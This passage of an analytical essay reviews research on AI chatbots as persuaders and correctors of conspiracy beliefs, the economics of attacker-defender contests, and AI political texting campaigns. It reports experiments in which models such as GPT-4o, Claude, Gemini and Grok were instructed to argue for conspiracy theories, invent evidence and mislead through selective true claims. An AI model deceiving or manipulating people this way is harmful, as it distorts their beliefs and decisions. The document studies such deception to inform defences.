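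The first experiment used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o without its usual safeguards, and the instructions allowed it to invent evidence. Arguing for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points on average, and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1 points. The difference in size was not statistically significant, so truth had no clear advantage on average. It did have an advantage in producing large shifts, since 16% of people who heard the case against the theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

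People rated the misleading chatbot's arguments as stronger than the debunking chatbot's and said it gave them more new information. Their trust in AI also rose more after talking to it. Removing the safeguards mattered little, since the second experiment used the ordinary GPT-4o and still found a rise of 11.9 points and a fall of 12.9.

The researchers then showed participants who had heard the case for the theory a notice that the AI might have used false or fabricated information, and had them confirm that they understood it. These participants next talked to a fresh copy of GPT-4o, which rebutted each false claim from the earlier conversation. Belief in the theory fell by 19.2 points in the first experiment, to 5.8 points below its starting level. In the second it fell by 15.4 points, also to below its starting level.

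In the fourth experiment, newer models did the persuading (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4), but the older GPT-4o again did the correcting and still reversed the misleading effect. A defender may therefore not need a model as good as the attacker's. This time the people who had heard the accurate case also went through a corrective conversation, and their beliefs stayed corrected. This shows that the tool distinguished true from false and did not just talk people out of whatever they had last heard, which would offer no protection. However, GPT-4o was instructed to be honest when correcting. None of the experiments tested a dishonest "correction" of a true belief, and the first two give little reason to think that one would fail.

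#### What an instruction to be accurate changes

In the third experiment, GPT-4o had instructions to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Its case for the conspiracy theory raised belief by only 4.6 points, about two-thirds less than before, while its case against the theory lowered belief by 11.0 points, about as much as before. The increase was smaller partly because, in about 15% of the conversations where GPT-4o was supposed to promote the theory, it did not really do so and often argued against it.

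The remaining 4.6 points show a limit of claim-checking. A chatbot can mislead with true statements by choosing suggestive ones and leaving out their context, which is called paltering. Even in the most accurate quarter of the misleading conversations, belief rose by about 11 points in each of the first two experiments and by 5 in the third. A tool that checks one sentence at a time would pass most of what those chatbots wrote because the fault, as with the three clauses of the bill, is in how the statements combine.

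Suppliers can build some of this restraint into their models. In the fourth experiment, the instructions again allowed invented evidence, and three of the models complied, raising belief in the theory by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in most of the conversations where it was told to promote it, and belief fell by 14 points. Users of an open-weight model could remove this restraint.

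#### What people would share

The fourth experiment also asked participants, before and after the conversation, to write an imaginary social media post about their theory and say how likely they would be to publish it. Accurate conversations, which argued against the theory, had a much larger effect than misleading ones. They reduced the share of people who would publish a post supporting the theory by 23.9 percentage points and raised the share who would publish one opposing it by 22.2 points. Misleading conversations with Claude and with Grok each raised the share who would publish a supportive post by almost 9 points, which narrowly missed statistical significance, and those with Gemini had no detectable effect.

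People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they believe, since spreading falsehoods can damage their reputation. If real posts follow the same pattern, corrections would spread further than the claims they correct. For ethical reasons, the researchers did not ask anyone to publish anything, so the result covers only intentions.

### How many people a correction has to reach

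The figures from the first experiment give a rough idea of how widely a correction must spread to cancel the average effect of a misleading chatbot. Suppose the chatbot raises a group's belief by 13.6 points, and a share c of the group later sees a correction that lowers it by 19.2 points. Those who miss the correction keep the whole increase. The average change is then 13.6 − 19.2c, which is zero when c = 13.6/19.2, or about 71%. With the figures for the ordinary GPT-4o (11.9 and 15.4), the threshold is about 77%.

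| Share of misled people who see the correction | Average change if it works as in the experiment | Average change if it works half as well |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | +13.6 | +13.6 |
| 25% | +8.8 | +11.2 |
| 50% | +4.0 | +8.8 |
| 71% | 0.0 | +6.8 |
| 100% | −5.6 | +4.0 |

To cancel the average harm, the share of people a correction reaches, multiplied by the share of its experimental strength it keeps, must be at least 71%. A correction at half strength would therefore fail even if everyone saw it, and one that reached 85% of people at 85% strength would barely succeed. Even when the average harm is zero, some people remain misled. If a full-strength correction reaches 71% of people, the other 29% still believe the false claim as strongly as they did after using the chatbot, and they could decide a close election or what a wavering garrison does.

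Real corrections would probably do worse, for several reasons. In the experiment, the correction followed at once, before participants had repeated the claim to a friend or acted on it. The people who had set up the earlier chatbot also told participants that it might have deceived them, whereas a voter who hears from a newspaper that a campaign's chatbot lied may suspect the newspaper. The correcting model had the full text of the misleading conversation, including the persuader's instructions, whereas a claim-checker outside a private chat would have neither. The correction was also part of the survey, so nearly all participants saw it.

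The calculation also assumes one misleading conversation and one correction. The result changes if an attacker has the resources to return every week, and how much the defender must then spend depends on the competition between their budgets.

### Conspiracy theories that are still forming

Correcting quickly can be hard because there may be hardly any facts to use in the first days after an event. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (August 2026) tested AI debunking under these conditions in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*. One experiment took place 3 to 11 days after a gunman shot at Donald Trump in July 2024, and the other 6 to 8 days after the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The main analyses covered 472 and 1,042 American adults, respectively, who held conspiratorial views of the event.

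Half of the participants talked to a version of Google's Gemini instructed to argue them out of their theory. A quarter read a list of 15 checked facts about the event. The rest debated with the model whether cats or dogs make better companions. Compared with the cats-and-dogs debate, the debunking conversation lowered belief in the person's own theory by 7.0 points after the Trump shooting and 7.5 after the Kirk killing. It also lowered belief more than the list of facts did, by 5.6 and 6.5 points. The conversations lasted about seven minutes on average.

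When little was known about the gunman, as in the Trump case, the model relied less on facts and more often urged caution while the evidence was thin, recommended credible sources and asked people what would change their minds. This is good advice, but it discourages true suspicions as well as false ones. If officials really had staged an attack, a chatbot that told everyone to wait for the official investigation would help them. The researchers accept that some unfolding events may be real conspiracies. They hope debunking would fail in those cases, at least where evidence of the plot is available, but in the first few days it often would not be available.

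Working from recent news also led to errors. In 34 conversations in the second experiment, the model wrongly told people that Kirk had not been murdered. A false correction like that could make people less likely to trust the tool's later corrections.

The evidence on durability is mixed. Two months after the Trump study, police arrested a second would-be assassin, and the researchers asked participants about this new attempt rather than asking again about the original theory. Those who had been through the debunking conversation had about half the odds of believing that the truth about the new attempt would stay hidden from most people.

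One month after the Kirk study, the researchers asked participants about a mass shooting at a church in Michigan. The earlier conversation had no detectable effect on their answers (a difference of 0.5 points). It appeared to lower belief in other popular conspiracy theories by 3.3 points, but this was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for who had come back to answer. In a separate correlational analysis, which they call suggestive, the researchers estimated that 12% of each person's original change of mind carried over to the church shooting and 19% to the other theories.

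### Attention, timing and trust

People have to pay attention to a tool before it can counter misuse, and they may not want to. Even among survey participants, 32 people in the Trump study left the debunking conversation early, compared with 3 in the conversation about pets, which had about half as many participants. A claim-checker that waits for questions will mostly reach people who already have doubts, so the tool probably has to appear where the claim does, in the feed or the chat window. Readers also have to act on its objections, since audiences often fail to notice inaccurate claims themselves. Where few people will make that effort, it is better to give the tool to a judge, an editor or a committee that is obliged to check.

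The correction has to come before people act on the claim. A voter who learns the day after an election that a claim was false cannot change her vote, and soldiers who joined a coup because they thought it had already succeeded may be unable to withdraw safely. For decisions like these, the tool has to be ready in advance, with someone already watching for the claim. A few days may be soon enough for a slower process, such as a parliamentary inquiry, although the tool's output will then have to make clear how little anyone knows.

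Trust is the hardest condition to meet, because people have to trust the tool and the tool has to deserve it. When Costello and colleagues pooled their four experiments, they found that people who trusted AI more were more easily persuaded, whichever side the chatbot argued, while frequent users of AI were harder to persuade. Greater trust in AI would therefore make both misleading and corrective chatbots more persuasive. Telling people that they are dealing with an AI may help them resist. *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (2026) reports that people who knew or suspected that an AI was involved were more critical of its arguments. But people would be just as suspicious of an honest claim-checker that identified itself as an AI, and a dishonest persuader has no reason to disclose that it is one. Defenders need people to trust particular tools that have earned that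 trust by having a public record of accuracy and a supplier that the people under scrutiny do not control.

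## When does an advantage in compute decide the contest?

Correcting one misleading conversation is much easier than answering an opponent who returns every week with new arguments and a larger budget. A ministry might run its AI persuader ten times as much as a newspaper can run its claim-checker. The newspaper's chances then depend on how strongly extra compute affects the outcome and how much less compute it takes to check a claim than to make one.

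Economists study rivalries like this with a contest success function, a formula that turns each side's spending into its chance of winning. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya mention its use in studying tournaments, armed conflict, sports and rent-seeking (spending money to win favours such as a monopoly or a subsidy). The best-known version comes from Gordon Tullock's work on rent-seeking.

### Tullock's formula

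Suppose actor A spends x and a rival spends y. A prevails with probability

x^m / (x^m + (ky)^m)

The exponent m measures how strongly spending decides the outcome. When m is close to zero, each side has a nearly even chance whatever anyone spends. When m is 1 and both sides' spending is equally effective, each side's chance of winning is its share of the total spending. As m grows, the bigger spender becomes almost certain to win. k measures how much more effective each unit of the rival's spending is. If the rival can check a claim with a tenth of the compute it takes to invent a convincing one, k is 10.

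In the table below, the ministry is actor A and spends ten times as much as the newspaper. The numbers illustrate the formula and are not estimates of any real contest.

| The newspaper's position | Its chance if m = 0.3 | Its chance if m = 1 | Its chance if m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No access to the tool (y = 0) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Access, and its spending goes as far as the ministry's (k = 1) | 33% | 9% | 1% |
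| Access, and its spending goes 3 times as far (k = 3) | 41% | 23% | 8% |
| Access, and its spending goes 10 times as far (k = 10) | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Access, and its spending goes 30 times as far (k = 30) | 58% | 75% | 90% |

Access, budget and ease of checking are separate quantities, and a policy may change only one of them. A free subscription moves the newspaper from the first row to the second, which gives it a one in three chance if m is 0.3 but almost no chance if m is 2. A grant of computing time raises y. Better checking methods raise k, and because the formula multiplies k by y, cutting each check to a tenth of the computing time helps as much as a tenfold budget. For some tasks k may be below 1, as an audit exemption spread over three distant clauses, for example, could take more work to find than to write.

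The exponent m determines how large a spending gap a defender can withstand. With k = 1, a defender still has a one in four chance of winning when its opponent outspends it by 39 to 1 if m is 0.3, by 3 to 1 if m is 1, and by 1.7 to 1 if m is 2. The value of m has to be measured, and it may differ between persuasion and research.

The exponent also affects how best to distribute computing time. Doubling the newspaper's budget in the second row raises its chance from 33% to 38%, from 9% to 17%, or from 1% to 4%, depending on the exponent. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, shows that when m is above 1, each extra unit of spending at first raises a side's chance by more than the one before. If m is 2, this continues until the side's chance reaches 25%. A funder would then do better to give one newsroom a large budget than ten newsrooms small ones, if each faces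 the ministry alone.

Hirshleifer notes that the result can be a share of the prize rather than a chance of winning all of it. A one-in-three chance that a court blocks a power grab is worth having. But if the ministry persuades two-thirds of voters and the newspaper one-third, the newspaper's side loses the referendum. Majority voting can therefore turn a modest advantage in persuasion into complete victory, even when m is low.

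### What a side keeps if it spends nothing

The zeros in the first row of the table come from the form of Tullock's formula, which gives everything to the only side that spends. Hirshleifer proposes an alternative that depends on the difference between the two budgets instead of their ratio:

1 / (1 + e^(c(y − x)))

Here c measures how much each unit of difference counts, and a side that spends nothing still has some chance. Hirshleifer thinks this form suits conflicts with places to take refuge, imperfect information and a victor who gets tired or distracted. It also seems to fit public opinion better, because people already have beliefs when a campaign begins, and even the unopposed chatbots in Costello and colleagues' experiments shifted beliefs only part of the way.

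The two forms give different predictions about cheaper compute. If both sides' budgets double, Tullock's formula leaves their chances unchanged. In the difference form, with c = 0.04, a side that spends 20 against 10 wins 60% of the time, while a side that spends 200 against 100 wins 98% of the time. Under that form, growth would favour the richest actor even if the ratio between budgets stayed the same. Neither formula comes from data on AI persuasion, so it is still an open question which prediction holds there.

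Under the difference form, one side may also give up. In one of Hirshleifer's examples, the prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other. The first side does best by spending about 66, and the second side's best reply is to spend nothing and keep a 6.7% share, since competing would cost it more than it would gain. Many political disputes have similarly unequal stakes. The audit exemption may be worth a great deal to the ministry but only a few pounds a year to each taxpayer, so taxpayers may never check the bill, even with free access to an excellent claim-checker.

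### When both sides spend more

The offence–defence balance is how much a defender must spend to offset a given amount of attacker spending. Some older accounts in military studies treated it as a fixed ratio, so that if $3 million of attack just overcomes $1 million of defence, $6 million just overcomes $2 million. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue that the ratio can change as both sides invest more. In several kinds of conflict, they expect growing investment to help the attacker at first and the defender later.

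One of their cases is the search for "zero days", software flaws that attackers can exploit because the people responsible for the software don't know about them. Their simplified model assumes that a program has a fixed number of flaws and that each unit of effort uncovers one of them. The two sides find flaws independently, and the attacker can use only those the defender has missed. The table below shows the formula's results for a program with 100 flaws. The last column applies the formula to an attacker who invests ten times as much as the defender.

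| Flaws the defender finds | Usable flaws if the attacker invests equally | Usable flaws if the attacker invests ten times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 |
| 50 | 25 | 50 |
| 90 | 9 | 10 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

When both sides use little compute, they rarely find the same flaws, so the attacker can use nearly everything it finds. As the defender gets close to finding every flaw, the attacker has almost none left to use. An attacker with ten times the compute does far better in the early rows, but once it has found all 100 flaws, more compute doesn't help it, while the defender can keep removing flaws. When the defender has found 90, the tenfold advantage gives the attacker one extra usable flaw.

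The model assumes that no new flaws appear during the search. Garfinkel and Dafoe also find that the defender does better when the two sides tend to discover the same flaws, and they suggest that automated tools may make this more common. That is a reason to give defenders the same AI model that attackers use, although panels that judge arguments seem to do better with a variety of models.

This pattern occurs whenever four conditions hold together. First, a full defence at any one point stops an attack there. Second, a defender with enough resources can cover every point. Third, the attacker can find gaps until the defender has covered every point. Fourth, the attack as a whole achieves something if it succeeds at even one point, and fails only if it fails at all of them.

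Missile defence probably fails the second condition, because interceptors would collide with one another if a ship fired enough of them to block every path. Suppose each incoming missile meets one interceptor that has an 80% chance of destroying it, and every missile that gets through hits the ship. Ten missiles then produce two hits on average and a hundred produce twenty, so the ship is worse off when both sides spend more.

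Attempts to mislead people could resemble either case. A bill has a fixed text, so a well-equipped newspaper might come close to checking everything that matters. This would take a good method as well as compute, because a bill with 2,000 clauses contains about 1.3 billion combinations of three clauses. A stream of new rumours is more like the missiles. If ten times as many rumours meet ten times as many rebuttals, and each rebuttal works as well as before, ten times as many rumours survive. This comparison is speculative, since Garfinkel and Dafoe leave to future work even social engineering, in which attackers trick people into giving them access.

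Defenders can benefit from investing more only if they do so, and Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, object that many organisations spend very little on security. They cite a UK government survey in which 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks and 19% had given staff any cybersecurity training in the past year. Firms that spent little may have been right to expect few attackers to bother with them while attacks needed scarce skilled people, but Murphy and Stone expect AI to make attacks cheap enough to change that. Small towns may be in a similar position with propaganda. Few propagandists had a reason to target a town of 5,000 people when each campaign needed human writers, and such a town may have no reporter left to reply.

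### Why a defender's early advantage can shrink

The contest formula has a fixed k, but an attacker can try to lower it. *The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) models an attacker and a defender who both invest in AI for cybersecurity. The attacker's investment strengthens its attacks and also makes the defender's tools less effective, for instance by helping the attacker evade them. Bono calls this loss of effectiveness the adversarial discount.

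Bono compares the two sides by dividing the effect of the attacker's next unit of investment on the chance of a breach by the effect of the defender's next unit. If this ratio, R, is below 1, the defender's next unit has the larger effect. At any given level of attack, R rises linearly as the defender invests. For example, if R started at 0.5 and each unit of defence added 0.1 (invented numbers), the defender's marginal advantage would be gone after five units.

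Part of this rise comes from diminishing returns, which the contest formula already includes. The rest comes from the attacker's incentive to evade whatever defences exist. For example, the more reporters rely on the same claim-checker, the more a ministry gains by finding wording that gets past it.

R concerns only the next unit on each side, so an R above 1 does not mean that the attacker is winning. For a given level of attack, more defence always lowers the chance of a breach in this model. The two sides eventually settle at stable levels of investment if there is only one such outcome. If evasion is difficult, the attacker may stop using AI altogether, but if it is easy, both sides keep investing heavily.

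A defender who starts late eventually reaches the same position as one who starts early, but suffers more breaches before then. This is less reassuring in politics, where a single loss in the meantime may decide who controls the courts.

Bono's main remedy is for defenders to share information. In the version of the model where a defender has a fixed capacity to process warnings, protecting ten systems separately makes the starting value of R ten times as high as protecting one. If a warning from one system is half as useful for protecting the others as for protecting that system, R starts only 1.8 times as high. If warnings are equally useful for all systems, the number of systems doesn't affect the starting value of R.

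Something similar might work against a campaign that uses a chatbot to promise pensioners higher benefits and taxpayers lower spending. Ten local newspapers that each see only one of these promises might find nothing wrong, but they could find the contradiction by comparing them.

Bono expects defenders to share too little, because each pays for its own contribution while everyone benefits. They may also spend too much on private protection that only diverts attackers to someone else. This economic argument goes beyond the formal model, which takes the amount of sharing as given and leaves out the drawbacks of sharing. For rival newspapers, those could include losing an exclusive story.

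### The point at which attack stops paying

Attackers also choose how much to spend, and may decide that an attack isn't worth the cost. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, work out when this happens. In a Stackelberg model, one side commits first and the other responds. Here, the defender of an AI system first decides how much to invest in finding weaknesses and repairing damage after a successful attack. The attacker then decides how hard to search for a weakness.

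The two sides race to find the weakness. The attacker's chance of getting there first is its own search rate divided by the sum of both sides' rates, which is Tullock's formula with m = 1. If the attacker wins, it profits until the defender repairs the damage. It will not search at all if

discovery rate × repair rate ≥ v × r / c

where v is what the attacker gains per unit of time, r is how quickly a unit of effort finds weaknesses, and c is what that unit costs. The first small amount of effort raises the attacker's chance of success by r divided by the defender's discovery rate. Success is worth v divided by the repair rate, because faster repairs leave less time to profit. If the product of the two is no greater than c, even the first unit of effort doesn't pay.

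In the paper's numerical example, the right-hand side is 4. If the defender's discovery and repair rates are both 1, the attacker succeeds half the time. Doubling either rate lowers the attacker's success rate to 29%, and doubling both stops the attacks.

The condition does not depend on the attacker's total wealth. A ministry with a hundred times the newspaper's budget would still have no reason to spend it on misleading the public if the newspaper usually exposed the deception early and readers quickly corrected their beliefs. A large compute budget matters only if it makes each attempt cheaper or more productive. What the attacker stands to gain also matters, since control of a state may be valuable enough to justify attempts with little chance of success.

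Deterrence becomes much harder when nobody can undo the damage. If a president uses a deception to appoint loyal judges for life, the repair rate is close to zero, and the discovery rate would have to be enormous to make up for it.

A defender may also decide that full deterrence costs too much. For one set of costs, Majumdar and Chavan calculate that the defender's best plan leaves the attacker a one-in-three chance of success. Their defender bears its own losses, but when a newspaper doesn't pay for an investigation, the public bears most of the harm. Newspapers would therefore tend to spend less on investigations than the public needs.

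The paper also gives conditions under which testing and repair eventually remove every weakness. The number of weaknesses must be finite, and each must have a lasting chance of being found. Repairs have to work, and later updates must not undo them. With 1,000 weaknesses and at least a 5% chance of finding each one in any round, about 230 rounds are enough to be 99% sure of having fixed them all. If new weaknesses keep appearing, the defender may eventually fix each one but always have others left to fix.

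### From software to beliefs

Even in cybersecurity, it is unclear which side AI will help more. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) considers nine arguments that AI favors attackers and nine that it favors defenders, and concludes that the field is too varied for a single answer. Contests over beliefs raise further difficulties, and none of these models uses data about beliefs.

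A software company can write one repair that protects everyone who installs it, but a correction to a false belief has to reach people one at a time. Those who accept it may forget it or hear the claim again from someone they trust more, so Majumdar and Chavan's condition that repairs last is doubtful for beliefs. However, persuaders face a similar problem, because no single argument convinces everybody, whereas one flaw in a popular program can expose all its users at once.

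An AI assistant that answers millions of people resembles software in that its supplier can correct a false answer once for everyone who asks afterwards. A newspaper that can use the assistant but not change it has to ask the supplier to make the correction.

Repairs that cover many weaknesses at once may carry over better. Majumdar and Chavan consider a defender who finds one weakness at random in each round. With 100 separate weaknesses, fixing them all takes about 519 rounds on average. If they fall into ten equal families and one repair fixes a whole family, it takes about 29. A newspaper that explains how a misleading graph works might similarly prepare readers for graphs they have not seen, which would raise k more than rebutting graphs one at a time. The benefit would depend on how well readers applied the lesson to new cases.

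In a dispute over beliefs, attackers and defenders may also be hard to tell apart. The owner of a computer system can usually say who has permission to enter it, but a ministry and a newspaper that disagree will each claim to be protecting the public from the other's falsehoods. Lohn points out that even in cybersecurity the defender and the target can be different parties. In public debate the target is usually the reader, who may not want protection from either side.

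Easy checking helps whoever is responding to a claim, even if that side is wrong. If the newspaper reports the exemption correctly but gets one date wrong, the ministry can use the same claim-checker to find the mistake and cast doubt on the whole story. Nothing in the contest formula gives the truthful side an advantage, so an honest side gets a larger k only if something else provides it. An instruction to be accurate, like the one Costello and colleagues tested, might do so if the ministry cannot remove it.

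Deterrence works differently too. Murphy and Stone believe that the threat of prosecution prevents some cyberattacks, but a misleading argument is often legal and may require little more than compute and some risk to the speaker's reputation. It is good when an attacker gives up in cybersecurity, but in politics the side that gives up may be the honest one. A ministry that answered every critical article within minutes, with a thousand slightly different replies, could make criticism pointless for a small newspaper. If the ministry counted as the defender, the newspaper's silence would be successful deterrence under Majumdar and Chavan's condition.

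## How much persuasive power does compute buy?

A ministry with ten times a newspaper's compute could use it to persuade people by running a larger model, having the model write more in each conversation, or holding more conversations. Experiments have measured the effects of the first two fairly well. The third depends on whether people will talk to a political chatbot, and most of those invited so far have not.

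### A larger model

When models wrote single messages, their size made little difference to how persuasive they were. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, had 24 language models write 720 messages on American political issues and tested them in an experiment with 25,982 people. The most advanced models were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size. The larger models' lead seemed to come from writing coherently and staying on topic, so a model that could already do both would gain little from being larger.

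Model size matters somewhat more in conversation. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports research in which 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with AI models instructed to persuade them. The research covered 19 models and 707 issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared these ratings with a control group's. Talking to GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written.

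Each tenfold increase in training compute added about 1.6 points to a model's persuasive effect (95% interval 1.1 to 2.1). The average effect across all conditions was 9.4 points, so a model trained with ten times the compute was roughly a sixth more persuasive.

Even that may be too high for the models people actually use. When the researchers gave open models of different sizes identical post-training, a tenfold increase in scale added 1.8 points. Among models that companies had post-trained in their own ways, it added only 0.3 points, with an interval from -1.2 to 1.9. The clearest comparison was between two versions of GPT-4o that were thought to be the same size and differed only in post-training. The newer one was 3.5 points more persuasive, which is more than the 3.2 points the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in scale. It was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and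 Grok-3, which were probably much larger.

### Post-training on a small budget

An actor without a frontier model can also make a small one more persuasive. The researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict which replies would change people's minds. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one the reward model scored highest. This raised the effect of Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1-8B from about 6 points to about 9, level with GPT-4o, an older but far larger and more expensive model.

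Writing a dozen drafts takes roughly a dozen times as much inference compute as writing one, so in this case extra compute did increase persuasion. But the same method made models from the big developers only 0.6 points more persuasive on average. The researchers suspect that those models' drafts were too similar for the choice among them to matter much.

Personal data helped even less. The team tried giving models a participant's explanation of their views and, in some versions, their age, gender, party and other details. Personalisation added 0.4 points on average and never more than 1 point. The experiment gives little support to the fear that chatbots persuade mainly by tailoring their arguments to each voter, though a government's tax and health records might be more useful than a short questionnaire.

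These results cover models available by May 2025. Later that year, Chen, Kalla and Le tested seven models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 19,145 people (*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, 2026). They measured the share of people who took the chatbot's side, which isn't directly comparable with an average shift on a 100-point scale. On whether illegal immigrants should qualify for lower college fees, the chatbots raised support by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a short campaign video.

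In an earlier study with other colleagues, the same three researchers found that Claude 3.5 and 3.7 were only about as persuasive as campaign videos (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*). Newer models may argue better, but some of the improvement may come from length. They wrote medians of 614 and 757 words per conversation in the two later experiments, compared with fewer than 300 in the earlier ones.

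The choice of supplier also made a clear difference. On the minimum wage, Claude Sonnet 4.5 persuaded 16.7% of people and Grok 4 persuaded 10.7%. Companies don't publish the sizes of these models, so the comparison can't separate the effect of scale from that of post-training. But it suggests that a campaign could gain several percentage points by switching supplier, without paying anyone to train a larger model.

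### More words in each conversation

Chatbots in the 2025 experiments were most persuasive when they were told to give plenty of facts and evidence. Their effect was then 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when they were simply told to be persuasive. Across instructions, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

Accuracy fell as persuasion rose. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. But the false claims don't seem to have made it more persuasive. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. Accuracy may fall because a model told to produce one fact after another runs out of true ones.

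*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly how much speed and length matter, using four experiments with 18,978 text conversations. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the policy positions they expected to argue best, had about eight hours of paid research time and could win up to £1,000. They moved people by 8.3 points on average, and AI moved people 4.6 points more.

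The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters in two four-hour sessions. The debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them, see which of their conversations had worked, and look up what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with more checkable claims, but AI still led by 4.1 points.

The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers limited its speed and message length to match theirs (a difference of 0.0 points, give or take 1.7). Without the limit, the AI replied in under a second with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. The limit also cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across all the groups of humans and versions of AI, the number of claims predicted persuasion very closely.

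People were poor at noticing when those claims were false. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether people felt their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05), and they felt they learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. Accurate claims persuade about as well as inaccurate ones, so an honest campaign can compete on volume, but it has to spend time checking what its model writes, while a dishonest campaign can skip that work and its audience will rarely penalise it.

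More claims may not always make an AI more persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le found that the same instruction to give facts made Claude and Grok more persuasive but cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 to 11.0 percentage points. Conversations with more named sources and numbers also weren't reliably more persuasive. The experiment that slowed the AI is stronger evidence because the researchers changed the limit themselves. But they changed speed and length together, so it can't show which mattered more.

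Writing at this speed doesn't take an unusual amount of compute. In the debater experiments, the AI wrote about 1,900 words in an unrestricted conversation. Chen and colleagues paid around 5 cents for the computing behind conversations of fewer than 300 words, so 1,900 words at the same rate would cost about 35 cents. A newspaper or a small charity could afford a single conversation as easily as a ministry could.

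Writing still more would soon exhaust the reader's patience. Going from 12 claims to 37 added 4.2 points. If that pattern continued, another tripling might add about four more, but the reader would have to read nearly 6,000 words in one chat. Writing quickly is mostly an advantage that people who use AI have over people who don't. Broad access removes most of that advantage, because two rivals with ordinary commercial models can both write as much as anyone will read in a conversation.

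### More conversations

Suppose two campaigns in a city of a million voters use the same model, which shifts the people it talks to by 10 points. Each holds 10,000 conversations. The table shows what one campaign would gain from different improvements. It uses the 2025 estimates for scale and post-training and assumes that every extra conversation reaches a new person.

| What the campaign adds | People it talks to | Average shift among them | Average shift across the city |
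|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10,000 | 10.0 points | 0.10 points |
| A model with ten times the training compute | 10,000 | 11.6 points | 0.12 points |
| Post-training that adds 3.5 points | 10,000 | 13.5 points | 0.14 points |
| Ten times as many conversations | 100,000 | 10.0 points | 1.00 points |

To match the last row in only 10,000 conversations, a model would have to move everyone it talked to by 100 points, the whole length of the scale.

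The same numbers give a rough value for m, the exponent in Tullock's contest formula that measures how strongly spending decides the outcome. When two campaigns divide the total persuasion between them, a campaign with the larger model gets 54%, which corresponds to an m of about 0.06. A campaign that instead has ten times as many conversations as its rival gets 91%, which corresponds to an m of 1. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* (Tappin, 2025) makes a similar argument about digital content in general.

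However, ten times the compute doesn't buy ten times as many conversations, because advertising to find participants costs far more than computing. In 2025, Chen and colleagues spent $199.74 advertising a political chatbot on Meta's platforms, and 55 people wrote at least one message to it. Each conversation cost $3.68, including about 5 cents for computing. Free computing would have saved just over 1%. Even if the conversations had been as long as those in the debater experiments, computing would have made up less than a tenth of the cost.

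Paying people to talk helped only a little. When the researchers offered $1 for a conversation, 73 of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement (0.9%) exchanged at least two messages with the chatbot. At that rate, showing the advertisement to half of all American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations. The researchers estimate that these would yield 57,000 votes if the chatbot had the same lasting effect on the public as on paid survey participants. That assumption is probably generous, because the people who came through Meta seemed less engaged than the survey participants.

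Chen and colleagues estimate that persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with ordinary video advertising. The comparison depends heavily on how well each method works outside an experiment. They assumed that the chatbot would keep its full effect, but that a real advertisement would have only 1% of the effect measured in their survey. That was the lowest figure given by any of the 12 experts they consulted. The median figure was 14%, which would lower the cost of advertising to about $7 per persuaded voter. Video advertising would then be much cheaper than a chatbot, and it is also easier to expand.

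### What real campaigns have managed

An example from the 2026 American election season shows a similar drop from people contacted to people who replied. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April, a group supporting the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, used an AI assistant to text voters it had identified as undecided. According to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026), more than 1.1 million people received the texts and just over 10,000 replied, again about one in a hundred. Even if one in twenty of them changed their vote, that would be only about 500 votes in a race Taylor won easily.

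Companies that sell these services give somewhat higher figures. In *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (Javaid, 2026), a partner at the firm Vector Political said that 5–10% of people respond to its texts and 10–20% of those exchange ten or more messages, which would be between one in 200 and one in 50 of the people contacted. The firm said it had sent 2.5 million texts this year and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations. Neither these figures nor the Wisconsin ones measure whether anyone changed their mind.

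A Republican strategist told Javaid that a person almost always writes and sends the first text, and the AI takes over only if the voter answers. Most of the computing therefore happens after the campaign has the voter's attention, so a bigger computing budget does little to get that attention.

Rivals can also use up people's attention. A woman in Ohio told Javaid that she sometimes got five political texts a day, couldn't tell who had sent them and was "super, super annoyed" by them. Jessica Alter, whose organisation helps Democratic campaigns with technology, said political texting worked until campaigns overused it. If a rich campaign responds by sending ten times as many messages, people may start ignoring texts from everyone, including a newspaper trying to correct the campaign's claims.

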